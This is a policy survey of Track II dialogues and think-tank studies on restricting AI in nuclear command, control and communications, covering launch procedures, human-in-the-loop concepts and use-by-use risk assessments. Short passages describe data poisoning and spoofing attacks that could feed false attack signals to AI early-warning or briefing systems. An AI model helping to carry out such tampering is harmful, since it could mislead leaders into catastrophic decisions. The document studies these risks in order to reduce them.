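# Track II and Expert Recommendations on Restricting AI in Nuclear Launch Decisions

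## Track II diplomacy and how a nuclear launch is decided

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union began using computers to watch for missile attacks and send launch orders. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that turns data into predictions, recommendations or decisions, could now take over more of that work. Since about 2019, think tanks, scientists' networks and former officials from rival states have proposed limits on AI's role in it. They share a fear that software might decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or push a leader into a wrong decision. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, find no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a person in control.

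### Who meets, and why governments let them

Diplomats call negotiation between governments Track I. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials from different countries meet without representing their governments. A Track 1.5 dialogue adds serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. Their presence brings the discussion closer to the people who write policy but probably makes it less candid, since an official risks more than a professor does by speculating about his own country's launch procedures.

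Governments have practical reasons to tolerate unofficial talks. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He gave two such reasons in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation with his colleague Ryan Hass. First, a government can disown whatever an unofficial meeting produces, so participants are free to try out ideas that no negotiator has approved. Second, outside experts have time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies of a single issue, and officials do not. In Edelman's account, trust plays little part, and each side talks because it worries about an unintended conflict.

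Ideas from these dialogues reach policy through the participants, who publish, talk to officials at home and sometimes move in and out of government, as Hass and Edelman both have. Officials adopt only the ideas that suit them. Unofficial talks may also help official ones start better. Hass called the Biden administration's one formal AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. It is hard to establish how often any of this works, because the deniability that makes a government willing to listen also leaves few records of what it heard, and the people who know most about the dialogues run them. Edelman said that Track II can never have more access than government diplomats, but he hopes it contributes better ideas.

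Foundations and governments pay for the research around Track II talks. Longview Philanthropy funded *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), which Saltini, Mishra and Reiner wrote at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, to prepare people for crisis exercises. The German Foreign Office paid for *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

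### The command system and the software

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. The American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It has to meet what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement: a launch order from the president must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without his authority. These demands are in tension because speed and automation help orders get through, but most of the checks against accidental or unauthorized detonation take time.

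Most of these systems also serve conventional forces, as Saltini and colleagues point out. So a tool the military buys for conventional war can end up in the nuclear chain without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command.

"AI" here covers software as different as rules-based programs and machine learning. In a rules-based program, engineers write the rules, such as raising an alert if a heat source reaches a certain brightness and moves along a certain kind of path. Such programs are predictable, and a person can trace why they gave a result, but somebody has to update them for every situation the rules do not cover. In machine learning, developers feed an algorithm many examples, and it adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the expected ones. The model then applies the patterns it has learned to new data. This works well on images and sonar signals but less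 well where examples are scarce, and there are very few examples of nuclear crises and almost none of nuclear use.

A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous amounts of text so that it can summarise, answer questions and draft plans. It can also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Because the model has billions of parameters, nobody can easily work out how a given input led to a given answer.

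### From detection to launch

The American launch procedure is the best documented. It gives the decision to one person. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him, according to a separate paper on launch authority by the Congressional Research Service. (Other states differ: India and Pakistan place authority in bodies that their prime ministers chair.)

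In the first step, detection, infrared satellites pick up a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground-based radars track it later, in mid-flight. US practice is to confirm an attack with two independent kinds of sensor, a rule called dual phenomenology. This is because a fault or unusual light that triggers a false alarm in an infrared detector is unlikely to put a matching false track on a radar. Rules-based software already does the first sorting. SIPRI describes programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Machine learning might pick out harder targets, such as hypersonic missiles, and the Pentagon is exploring that for missile defence. Language models are of little use for detection.

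Officers must then assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Machine learning can probably contribute most here, because it can combine many streams of data faster than analysts can. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that NORAD, the US–Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, has a system called Pathfinder that fuses data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and help tell warheads from decoys. But fusion could also undercut the two-sensor rule, which is useful because the sensors are independent. If one program merges satellite and radar data before any person has looked at either, an error in that program could look like agreement between the sensors.

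If the warning stands, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior military officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who describe the attack and explain his options. Decision-support software, which selects, summarises or ranks information for a decision-maker, could prepare this briefing. Rules-based displays could show tracks and predicted impact points, and machine learning could estimate how likely each interpretation of the data is. A language model could condense many intelligence reports into one page, but it could omit an analyst's doubts. Nothing in the Congressional Research Service's account suggests that a language model is used in this process today.

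The president then chooses an option. A military aide carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if time allows, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command that would carry out the order, for an alternative. Rules-based programs already help with rapid targeting. Machine learning could go further by reordering the target list as new information comes in, which planners call adaptive targeting, and a language model could draft the alternatives. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that leaders with little time could end up choosing from a menu that algorithms had devised.

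To authenticate the order, the president identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, known as the "biscuit". Ordinary rules-based software can match the codes, because the task requires no machine learning or language processing. The order is then sent to missile silos, submarines and bombers in emergency action messages, and SIPRI lists automated communication of these messages among the existing uses of rules-based AI. Saltini and colleagues see room for more advanced software that would find working routes through a network under attack faster than people could.

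Execution falls to the crews who receive the message and launch. Rules-based software helps to guide the missile. Machine learning could steer the vehicle that delivers the weapon: Russia has developed Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, which Vladimir Putin described in February 2024 as close to the end of its tests. (The Soviet Perimeter system went further, and automated part of the route to a launch order itself.)

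### The clock

A long-range missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection, assessment and launch procedures would leave the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide how to respond.

The ten-minute figure applies only if the president wants to retaliate after an attack is detected but before the warheads arrive, which a launch-on-warning posture allows. Critics say this posture invites disaster, since the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders of the present posture, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, reply that a president does not have to launch when the systems indicate an attack, because enough American forces would survive one.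 If they are right, the ten-minute limit is partly a choice, and a president could gain time by waiting as well as by buying faster software.

The dispute is about strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. AI can disturb it even without any role in ordering a launch. If one state's software became good at finding another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state would have reason to doubt that its forces could survive a first strike. It might then build more weapons or plan to use them earlier.

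### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action unless a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can stop it.

All three terms depend on which action is meant. A president who orders a launch is in the loop for the launch, but he may have had no part in an earlier step that his decision rests on, in which a program classified a sensor reading as a missile. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that such deference can shift a person from making the final decision to merely observing the machine's. The approval step would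 still exist on paper. Many experts therefore ask for *meaningful* human control, by a person with the knowledge, time and authority to question the output and reject it, but they have not agreed on a definition.

### What the three largest nuclear powers are known to use

American officials have become much more open about AI. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention it directly. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander, Richard Correll, telling a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. Correll was talking about analyzing large data streams, and STRATCOM's mission includes much besides launch orders, so his statement does not mean that software has launch authority. The US government told this year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases for "informing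 and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

It is harder to establish what AI the American warning system uses. Sarah Mineiro, who spoke in favour of more AI at CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), a Washington think-tank event, said that AI tools already process signals for missile warning and attack assessment. She was using a broad statutory definition of AI that could include much older software, so her claim is consistent with Mishra and Reiner's finding that AI in NC3 has so far been narrow, with each tool built for a specific function. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI is under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them, but those agreements concern research and model testing, so they are weak evidence about command systems.

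Even less is publicly known about Russia. SIPRI found signs of Russian interest in machine learning for air and missile defence. It also found that researchers at the Russian defence ministry had argued that current models are too opaque and hard to control to be used easily in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the country's land-based missiles. In May 2026, Russia declared that human judgment plays a decisive role in its handling of nuclear weapons.

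China has a simpler command system with little Cold War hardware, so Saltini and colleagues expect it to be able to adopt new technology quickly. Its military reportedly uses Ernie Bot, a language model from Baidu, in combat simulations. Chinese defence experts have described the lack of trustworthy AI as an obstacle to military use in general. This evidence doesn't establish whether China uses AI in nuclear command. SIPRI's survey also dates from September 2024, so it may be out of date.

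### Three kinds of proposal

Some proposals are prohibitions. Kimball, for instance, wants nuclear-armed states to pledge, by treaty or through parallel commitments, to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This would rule out a machine that launches them by itself.

Other proposals restrict only particular uses of AI. Kimball would keep AI out of nuclear target selection but accept it in early warning if it had no physical connection to launch authority. This separation is an example of what he calls a firebreak, a barrier that stops an AI output from leading to nuclear use without human approval.

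Other steps would reduce risk without banning anything. States could report regularly to a standing body of experts on the AI tools in their command systems, or move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would help even if the software stayed the same. The Federation of American Scientists memo also proposes that the Pentagon test AI tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

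The types of recommendation differ in what they would require of a government. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would change little for states that already say they have no such plans, though outsiders would struggle to verify compliance. Limits on AI in targeting or decision support would probably meet more resistance because they would restrict tools that military commanders want. Testing and reporting requirements are easier to accept, but a government could meet them conscientiously and still field a system that other states consider reckless.

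## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's use-by-use assessment

Restricting some uses of AI while permitting others requires knowing which uses are dangerous. Hruby and Miller (2021) made an early attempt to work this out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In July 2021, a month before the paper came out, the Senate confirmed her as the Energy Department's under secretary for nuclear security. M. Nina Miller had been an intern at NTI. Hruby and Miller thought that nuclear-armed states would inevitably consider AI for their weapons systems, and that its merits depended on the particular use and the political situation.

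They looked up to ten years ahead at five uses. Four belong to NC3: communications, early warning, decision support and automated retaliation, meaning a system that would launch nuclear weapons, or release authority to launch them, when preset conditions are met. The fifth is the autonomous nuclear-weapon system, which could steer itself or pick out its own target. For each use they asked what a military would gain, how the technology could fail and what would happen to strategic stability. Governments publish very little on the subject, so Hruby and Miller inferred most of the uses from what they knew of AI and of nuclear systems. They then placed all five on a chart, with benefit on one axis, risk on the other and colours for stability. They gave no scores and no formula, so the chart summarises expert judgment and measures nothing. In words, it comes to roughly this:

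| Use | Main benefit | Technical risk | Effect on stability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | Detects intruders, reroutes messages | Lowest of the five | Probably stabilising | Worth pursuing after tests in non-nuclear systems |
| Early warning | Combines sensor data faster | Errors that people may not catch in time | Probably stabilising with today's sensors, doubtful with new networks | Proceed cautiously |
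| Decision support | Fuller picture, more options | Low or in need of close study (they give both answers) | Probably stabilising if done carefully | Research and train first |
| Automated retaliation | Retaliation even if leaders are dead | Highest in NC3 | Most destabilising in NC3 | Avoid |
| Fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems | Evade defences, travel farther | High | Destabilising | Ban until the technology is proven |

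Hruby and Miller classify decision support inconsistently. In their executive summary, they group it with communications as relatively low in risk, but when they compare all five uses, they group it with early warning, among the tools whose risks need close study. The more cautious classification fits their account of how AI fails.

### How the software could fail

Most of the technical argument concerns data. Both rules-based and machine-learning software can fail suddenly and completely in situations that their rules or training examples do not cover, which engineers call brittle failure. More data would help, but nuclear forces produce little of the right kind. Militaries have data on the heat signatures of ballistic missile launches, but for a new or seldom-tested missile, engineers may have to add simulated signatures from physical models of rocket combustion. Failures of early-warning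 systems are even rarer, and a simulation includes only the failures its designers thought of.

Adversaries can also tamper with the data. In a poisoning attack, they add bad examples to the training set so that the model learns the wrong patterns, often without anyone noticing until it makes a mistake. In a spoofing attack, they alter the inputs to a trained model. A change to an image too slight for a person to see can make the model misclassify it. Hruby and Miller worry that a third party could feed an NC3 system fake signals of an incoming missile attack.

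Opacity makes these errors harder to catch. An officer who gets a surprising warning from a machine-learning model has no reasoning to check. He may reject a correct warning because it contradicts his experience, which Hruby and Miller call the trust gap, or accept a false one through automation bias. Some of the research they cite suggests that people start out too sceptical of automated advice and become too trusting over time.

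Secrecy is also a problem. Civilian machine learning advanced quickly because researchers shared data and code, and a military that trains its models on classified data may struggle to match that progress.

### From message routing to the dead hand

AI could monitor NC3 communications networks for intruders and reroute traffic when part of a network fails. Hruby and Miller expect this to calm a crisis. US and Russian doctrine at the time both allowed for a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure, and a government that can quickly restore its links has less reason to escalate. But any AI tool gives attackers something new to subvert. Hruby and Miller would have conventional forces use such software first and learn from its failures. They also warn that it could be destabilising if only one nuclear-armed state had it.

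Their verdict on AI in early warning depends on the sensors. AI could combine data from existing satellites and radars faster and help distinguish a nuclear attack from a conventional one or from something harmless. They think this would probably be stabilising if militaries managed the risk of error. That is a significant condition, because they also write that neither sufficiently transparent systems nor the protocols for testing them existed yet.

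New sensor networks are a harder case. The United States has a reason to build them because hypersonic missiles manoeuvre in flight and ground radars detect them late. A model could predict a missile's target from satellite tracks, but waiting for a more accurate prediction would leave the president less time to respond. Washington would regard such tracking as earlier warning, but Moscow would probably see it as a step towards shooting the missiles down, since it says it wants them to get past American defences. Similar satellite software might also spot mobile launchers preparing to fire, which would especially alarm China and North Korea because they rely on such launchers to survive a first strike.

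Faster warning is also not necessarily the best way to give the president more time to decide. Hruby and Miller cite a 2019 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The study found that faster warning would probably cost more and achieve less than other steps, such as preparing the president's advisers well and making nuclear forces harder to destroy.

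Decision support covers two jobs. Software could give leaders a better picture of events, for instance by establishing that no massive attack was under way while panic spread on social media. It could also propose responses, but Hruby and Miller were unsure that planners needed AI for this, because ordinary simulations can already calculate blast and radiation. AI might help by playing out a conflict against itself many times to see where each option leads. Programs have mastered the board game Go this way, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Nobody knows the rules by which a nuclear crisis escalates, so a program could train on rules that real adversaries don't follow.

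Another, more mundane danger is that a wrong analysis could pass between nuclear command and the Pentagon's new command network for conventional forces. In 2020 the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the two would exchange information.

Hruby and Miller reject automated retaliation after seriously weighing the arguments for it. A state may fear that a first strike will kill the only person who can order a reply, or destroy its weapons before it can use them. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American military educators, argued in 2019 that attacks were becoming too fast for people to answer. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known as the "dead hand", because it feared losing its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership failed, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. This apparently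 left the launch decision to people, but Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, has suggested that Perimeter might still mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack.

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, proposed a way to address the same fear without automation. While the missiles were in flight, the president would decide what the military should do if he died. It would carry out his decision only after it had confirmed several nuclear explosions and some hours had passed. Hruby and Miller find it hard to see why a nuclear war would go better at machine speed, since nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter one.

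### A ban until the technology is proven

Hruby and Miller define a fully autonomous nuclear-weapon system as one that could change course, avoid interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human involvement. No state had one in 2021. An ordinary ballistic missile does not count, because people fix its target and course before launch. Russia's Poseidon probably does not count either. Its warhead is so powerful that finding a precise target matters little, and Hruby and Miller think its operators would choose the detonation point in advance. Their ban might therefore not cover Poseidon, even though it comes closest to full autonomy.

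Hruby and Miller argue for a ban partly because the technology was immature. Software in 2021 had trouble identifying objects, reacting in real time, planning a route without GPS and resisting cyberattack. Engineers may solve these problems, so Hruby and Miller ask for a ban only until the technology is better understood and proven, with room for some semi-autonomous functions in the meantime. They also see possible benefits. A weapon that can evade defences makes retaliation more certain, and a state that can find targets more precisely may need fewer or smaller warheads.

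Their other objection is that adversaries could not predict what such a weapon would do, and might assume the worst and escalate. Better engineering does not obviously help with this and may make it worse, since a more capable weapon could do more things. A ban that ended once the technology worked would not address this objection.

Nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams had suggested a narrower ban, covering only autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller think the idea might deserve consideration later, but they think a ban on full autonomy would probably be easier to verify. They do not explain how an inspector would tell full autonomy from partial autonomy when the difference is largely in the software.

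Their three formal recommendations are milder:

- The United States should make research on lowering the technical risks a priority, including test methods and fail-safe designs, and publish it where security allows so that other nuclear-armed states can use it.
- Nuclear-armed states should declare their policies on AI. The sample declarations promise that people will always authorise nuclear use, that the state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems, and that decision-support software will always offer non-nuclear options as well as nuclear ones.
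- Experts and militaries should discuss the subject internationally, perhaps as a standing item for the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

Oddly, the sample promise on autonomous weapons has no expiry date, although the proposed ban does.

### Thirty-two interviews, four years later

By 2025 NTI's concerns had broadened. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked 32 experts how commercial technology, including AI, was changing the world in which nuclear forces operate. They did not seek a consensus. The interviewees included Hruby and Winnefeld. Most were American, and none came from a Russian, Indian or Pakistani institution. Some had close ties to NTI, including its chief executive, Ernest Moniz, and Ray Rothrock, a venture investor who helped pay for the study. The study is a good guide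 to what worries well-connected American specialists but offers little evidence of how far the rest of the world agrees.

Shaw and colleagues call a human in the loop "necessary but insufficient" because the person who makes the decision, as the policy requires, still relies on information that others can corrupt. Without tampering with the launch system, an adversary could use deepfakes, poisoned data and cyberattacks on sensors to try to convince a president that a false attack was real, that a real one was false, or that his own forces were disloyal. One interviewee worried that language models used in the president's briefings produce such polished documents that he might assume his staff had already exercised judgment over the contents.

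The people who operate the forces are exposed too. Russia blamed its soldiers' mobile phones for a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 of them on New Year's Day 2023. Missile crews also carry phones, and apps and data brokers collect information about the crews. Militaries screen crew members for disloyalty and for anything that could be used to blackmail them. In doing so, they assume that an adversary cannot change how vulnerable a person is, but Shaw and colleagues think software could now profile large numbers of people and deceive or harass each one individually. One interviewee imagined campaigns, years in preparation, that would cut a state's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more. The study does not test that figure, so it is best read as an illustration.

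Interviewees also feared that conflicts could escalate in new ways, because conventional weapons increasingly threaten nuclear ones. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks against five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Some interviewees worried that AI could help a state or a terrorist group find cheaper and better-hidden ways to enrich uranium, though they stressed that building and maintaining an arsenal would still be difficult.

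Shaw and colleagues also list opportunities for more reliable warning, forces that withstand attack better, and new arms control tools. For warning, they suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several different models would vote so that one model's error could not raise an alarm alone. Like the two-sensor rule, it works only if the sources are independent. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so the models would have to learn partly from synthetic data. If developers trained them all on the same simulations, they could all make the same mistake. To make forces more resilient, the United States could replace a few large satellites with many small ones. In arms control, cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs might let a state show that a base was keeping to agreed limits without revealing anything else about it.

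Shaw and colleagues ask Congress for a commission on nuclear security innovation, which would build on the Pentagon's classified fail-safe review. Their model is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Washington in its 2021 report to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They also want new bodies to bring commercial technology into the nuclear complex quickly, including one modelled on the Space Development Agency, whose motto means "Always Faster". That motto is uncomfortable for nuclear weapons work, given the warning Hruby and Miller had quoted that militaries rushing to field untested AI could start a race to the bottom on safety.

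### What changed, and what has aged

In 2021, Hruby and Miller asked where a military could safely use AI. By 2025, Shaw and colleagues were asking what happens to a nuclear force when everyone else has AI too. Judging each use separately doesn't help much with the later question, because a defence ministry has no control over an adversary's uses of AI, such as deepfakes. Unlike Hruby and Miller, Shaw and colleagues recommend no prohibitions and direct their requests only to the US government. The two papers also raise different concerns about secrecy. Hruby and Miller worried that it would leave military AI with too little data, while Shaw and colleagues worry that commercial data will reveal what militaries want to hide.

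The biggest gap in the 2021 paper, which came out more than a year before ChatGPT, is its omission of language models. Software can now draft response options in seconds, and Shaw and colleagues think it could show leaders diplomatic ways out that they would otherwise miss. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, urges the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks the dangers of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Hruby and Miller's condition for using such software was that its predictions be reliable, and none of this work settles whether they are.

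Hruby and Miller also reported that attackers were not yet successfully using AI to learn and improve their methods. That is no longer true, which complicates their assessment of communications, the use they considered safest. Networks now need automated defence more, but the defending software faces more capable attackers.

Their account of data and opacity has held up better. Shaw and colleagues give much the same warning about synthetic data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. If that is right, those risks will remain even as the technology matures, and a ban that lasts until the technology is proven could last a very long time.

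## Risk assessment at CNA and the Federation of American Scientists

A ban that lasts until AI is proven requires somebody to decide what counts as proof. Neither CNA nor the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has set that standard. CNA, a non-profit research organisation in Virginia, did some of the preliminary work by tracing how AI could raise or lower the chance of nuclear war. FAS, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, wants the Pentagon to assess AI tools before they enter NC3.

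### How CNA sorted the risks

The US State Department's arms control bureau commissioned CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), which came out in April 2023. The researchers first catalogued what the United States, Russia and China were doing with AI in their nuclear forces and gave rough odds for most entries. They were certain that the United States used rules-based software to combine warning data from several sensors, but they put the odds that China was pursuing AI for early warning at about even. They then sketched the forces that the three countries might field around 2035. At two one-day workshops, officials and outside experts worked through a loosely defined conflict involving these forces and brainstormed how AI might affect the risks. The mechanisms in the report are therefore informed hypotheses, and nobody has measured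 how likely they are.

McDonnell and colleagues define nuclear risk as both escalation (accidental, unauthorized or deliberate) and "mission failure", an attempt to use nuclear weapons that doesn't work. They argue that a failed strike would show the target that its enemy was willing to destroy it but had so far been unable to, which would give the target a strong reason to strike before the enemy tried again. A drawback of this definition is that a tool that makes nuclear weapons more reliable lowers one kind of risk even if it also makes a leader more willing to use them. The definition also leaves out arms racing, which they think AI affects only indirectly, although it is half of what strategic stability usually means.

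Their sorting comes to this:

| Effect on nuclear risk | Sources of the effect |
|---|---|
| Raises it | Technical faults, including poor training data, enemy tampering and systems that interact badly; human problems, including misplaced trust, lost skills and shorter decision times; changes in the military balance, or leaders' misreading of it |
| Lowers it | Better protection against accidents and theft; forces that survive an attack; more time for leaders; help with de-escalation |
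| Uncertain | Maintenance; stronger conventional forces; stronger nuclear forces; planning and decision support; air and missile defence |

NTI judged each use of AI separately, whereas CNA classified mechanisms, so the same use can appear in more than one row. Decision support appears in all three.

### From the software to nuclear use

Because most training data comes from peacetime, it can raise the risk even if every component works as its designers intended. For example, developers might train a decision-support program to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for a nuclear response. But in a war that has already caused thousands of casualties, an enemy who launches a cyberattack instead of more missiles may be trying to de-escalate. With no such war in its training data, the program could still recommend a nuclear response, and a president who relied on it could escalate against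 an enemy who was backing off.

Ordinary language can cause similar harm. A leader might ask whether an enemy attack is "likely", and the program might output "yes" because it estimates the probability at just above 50 percent. The leader could easily take that to mean a much higher probability.

AI could lower the risk by sending orders faster. According to CNA, a long-range missile lands in roughly 30 minutes, and crews need 5 to 15 of those minutes to carry out a launch order. A president who wants to launch before impact must therefore decide by minute 25, and perhaps by minute 15. Software that validates the order faster, or sends it straight to the crews, would make that deadline later and give the president more time to find out whether the attack is real.

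But those minutes also give people a chance to catch a mistake. McDonnell and colleagues imagine one program that passes launch authority to the highest surviving official it can reach, and another that distributes launch orders automatically. If the first malfunctioned, the second would leave little time to stop an unauthorised launch. They also warn that if all three powers speed up their forces, each could end up with less time than before.

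AI-guided conventional missiles would have an uncertain effect on the risk of nuclear use. To destroy mobile launchers hidden somewhere in a large area, a state might once have needed a barrage of nuclear warheads. AI that finds the launchers and guides missiles to them could let the state use conventional weapons instead, which would remove one reason for it to use nuclear weapons. But the other side's leaders, seeing their nuclear forces being destroyed, might decide to use what was left.

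McDonnell and colleagues say that whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk depends on how well it works, how leaders see the balance of power and whether new weapons embolden a state or make it feel secure. But nearly all their worked examples for conventional forces, nuclear forces and missile defence end in greater risk, so the "uncertain" row is probably more worrying than its label suggests. The label better fits simulators that train leaders for a crisis. A leader who can practise in private might try out nuclear options he would be embarrassed to suggest in front of his staff, and could come away either more or less willing to use them.

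The report does not conclude whether AI will make nuclear war more likely overall, partly because of an earlier failure in political science. Scholars spent years trying to classify weapons as offensive or defensive in order to predict wars, but couldn't agree even on barbed wire, which protects a defender but also helps an attacker hold captured ground. McDonnell and colleagues expected the same problem with AI.

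### Advice to a client

They gave the bureau three sets of recommendations, each broader than the one before:

- For nuclear operations, the United States should manage the risks within its own forces, talk to allies and competitors, and seek agreements among nuclear powers.
- For military AI in general, the people responsible for nuclear forces should work with the rest of the armed forces on the problems they share, and the government should cooperate with allies on technical questions and join wider discussions of AI safety and ethics.
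- For AI as a whole, the government should support research with industry, universities and other governments into how far people trust machines, how AI systems affect one another and which tasks suit them.

This is thin after such a detailed analysis. McDonnell and colleagues do not name any use that states should prohibit or say what an agreement among nuclear powers should contain.

According to its disclaimer, the report gives CNA's opinion and not the State Department's, and nothing in it suggests that officials dictated the findings. But the bureau set the questions. It asked how the United States could reduce the risks and capture the benefits, which left little room to consider whether the country should keep AI out of its nuclear forces altogether. The bureau's head, Mallory Stewart, also sat on the panel that discussed the report that April, according to CNA's *National Security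 Seminar Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*.

The same bureau also paid for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), and FAS later used that study's list of promising applications to brief its own experts. Because of this shared funding and material, agreement among these American reports is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Two roundtables in Washington

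FAS held roundtables on AI and nuclear weapons in February 2025 and February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for both, and its executive director wrote a background paper for the 2025 meeting.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a 2025 meeting of thirty people, including officials and congressional staff. The participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). They also thought that much of the system was too old to run modern AI, which gave the government time to write rules first. FAS recommended keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority, and training people to work critically with AI under stress.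 It also wanted the government to check whether changing doctrine or using a simpler technology would bring the same benefit at lower risk. In 2019, the Institute for Defense Analyses had made much the same point about faster warning.

The 2026 meeting was twice as large and included the AI industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) divides the possible uses of AI into eight areas. Participants saw less risk in weapons research and potentially extreme risk in decision support. They described AI models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general certificate of quality would mean little. FAS therefore proposed a testing regime specific to nuclear systems that would assess the people and the software together. It also worried about function creep, in which a tool approved for a harmless job is gradually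 used for a dangerous one. To prevent this, it proposed a "firebreak" that would bar moving a tool to a more sensitive job without a new review, further tests and fresh authorisation.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who had worked for the Joint Staff, described how function creep might reach the president. The president now has a binder of reference material, the "Black Book". Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. Later the software might offer information it inferred the president wanted, and finally it might recommend courses of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable by itself but probably adds risk.

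Even a rough ranking of uses by risk is hard to agree on. Participants in 2025 put planning and targeting among the riskier uses. In his paper for the 2026 meeting, Long put planning towards the safer end, partly because machine learning already helps analysts sort the satellite images behind American targeting. He also thought the risk of an AI false alarm in early warning was probably modest compared with that from the semi-automated system already in use. Both rankings rest on judgment, and probably only testing can settle which is right.

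### What an assessment would involve

A Federation of American Scientists memo, by a fellow in a six-month policy programme, describes who would do this testing. STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories would write the framework. The Pentagon's digital and AI office would then apply it with STRATCOM. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up on realistic data, how well operators and software perform together, and what both do under attack. The memo gives no threshold for failure. It would also have STRATCOM judge tools it wants to use, whereas a separate regulator oversees US nuclear power stations.

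In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the method of setting a threshold from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Early rules for reactors prescribed safety features regardless of how likely each accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the commission had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. Plant operators gained more freedom to choose how to meet such goals.

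To check a system against that limit, an analyst draws an event tree. It starts with a fault and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it. The yearly risk from that fault is its frequency multiplied by the chance that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Saltini and Pan use the example of software that invents data about a threat. With made-up numbers, and a last branch for the leader's decision, the tree might look like this:

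| Step | Officers check independent data | Officers see the same faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Software invents a threat | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Backup systems miss the error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Officers miss it too | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| **Accidental launch, per year** | **1 in 100 million** | **1 in 2 million** |

The system in the middle column is well within the limit. The system in the right column exceeds it fivefold, although it has the same software and the same number of people in the loop.

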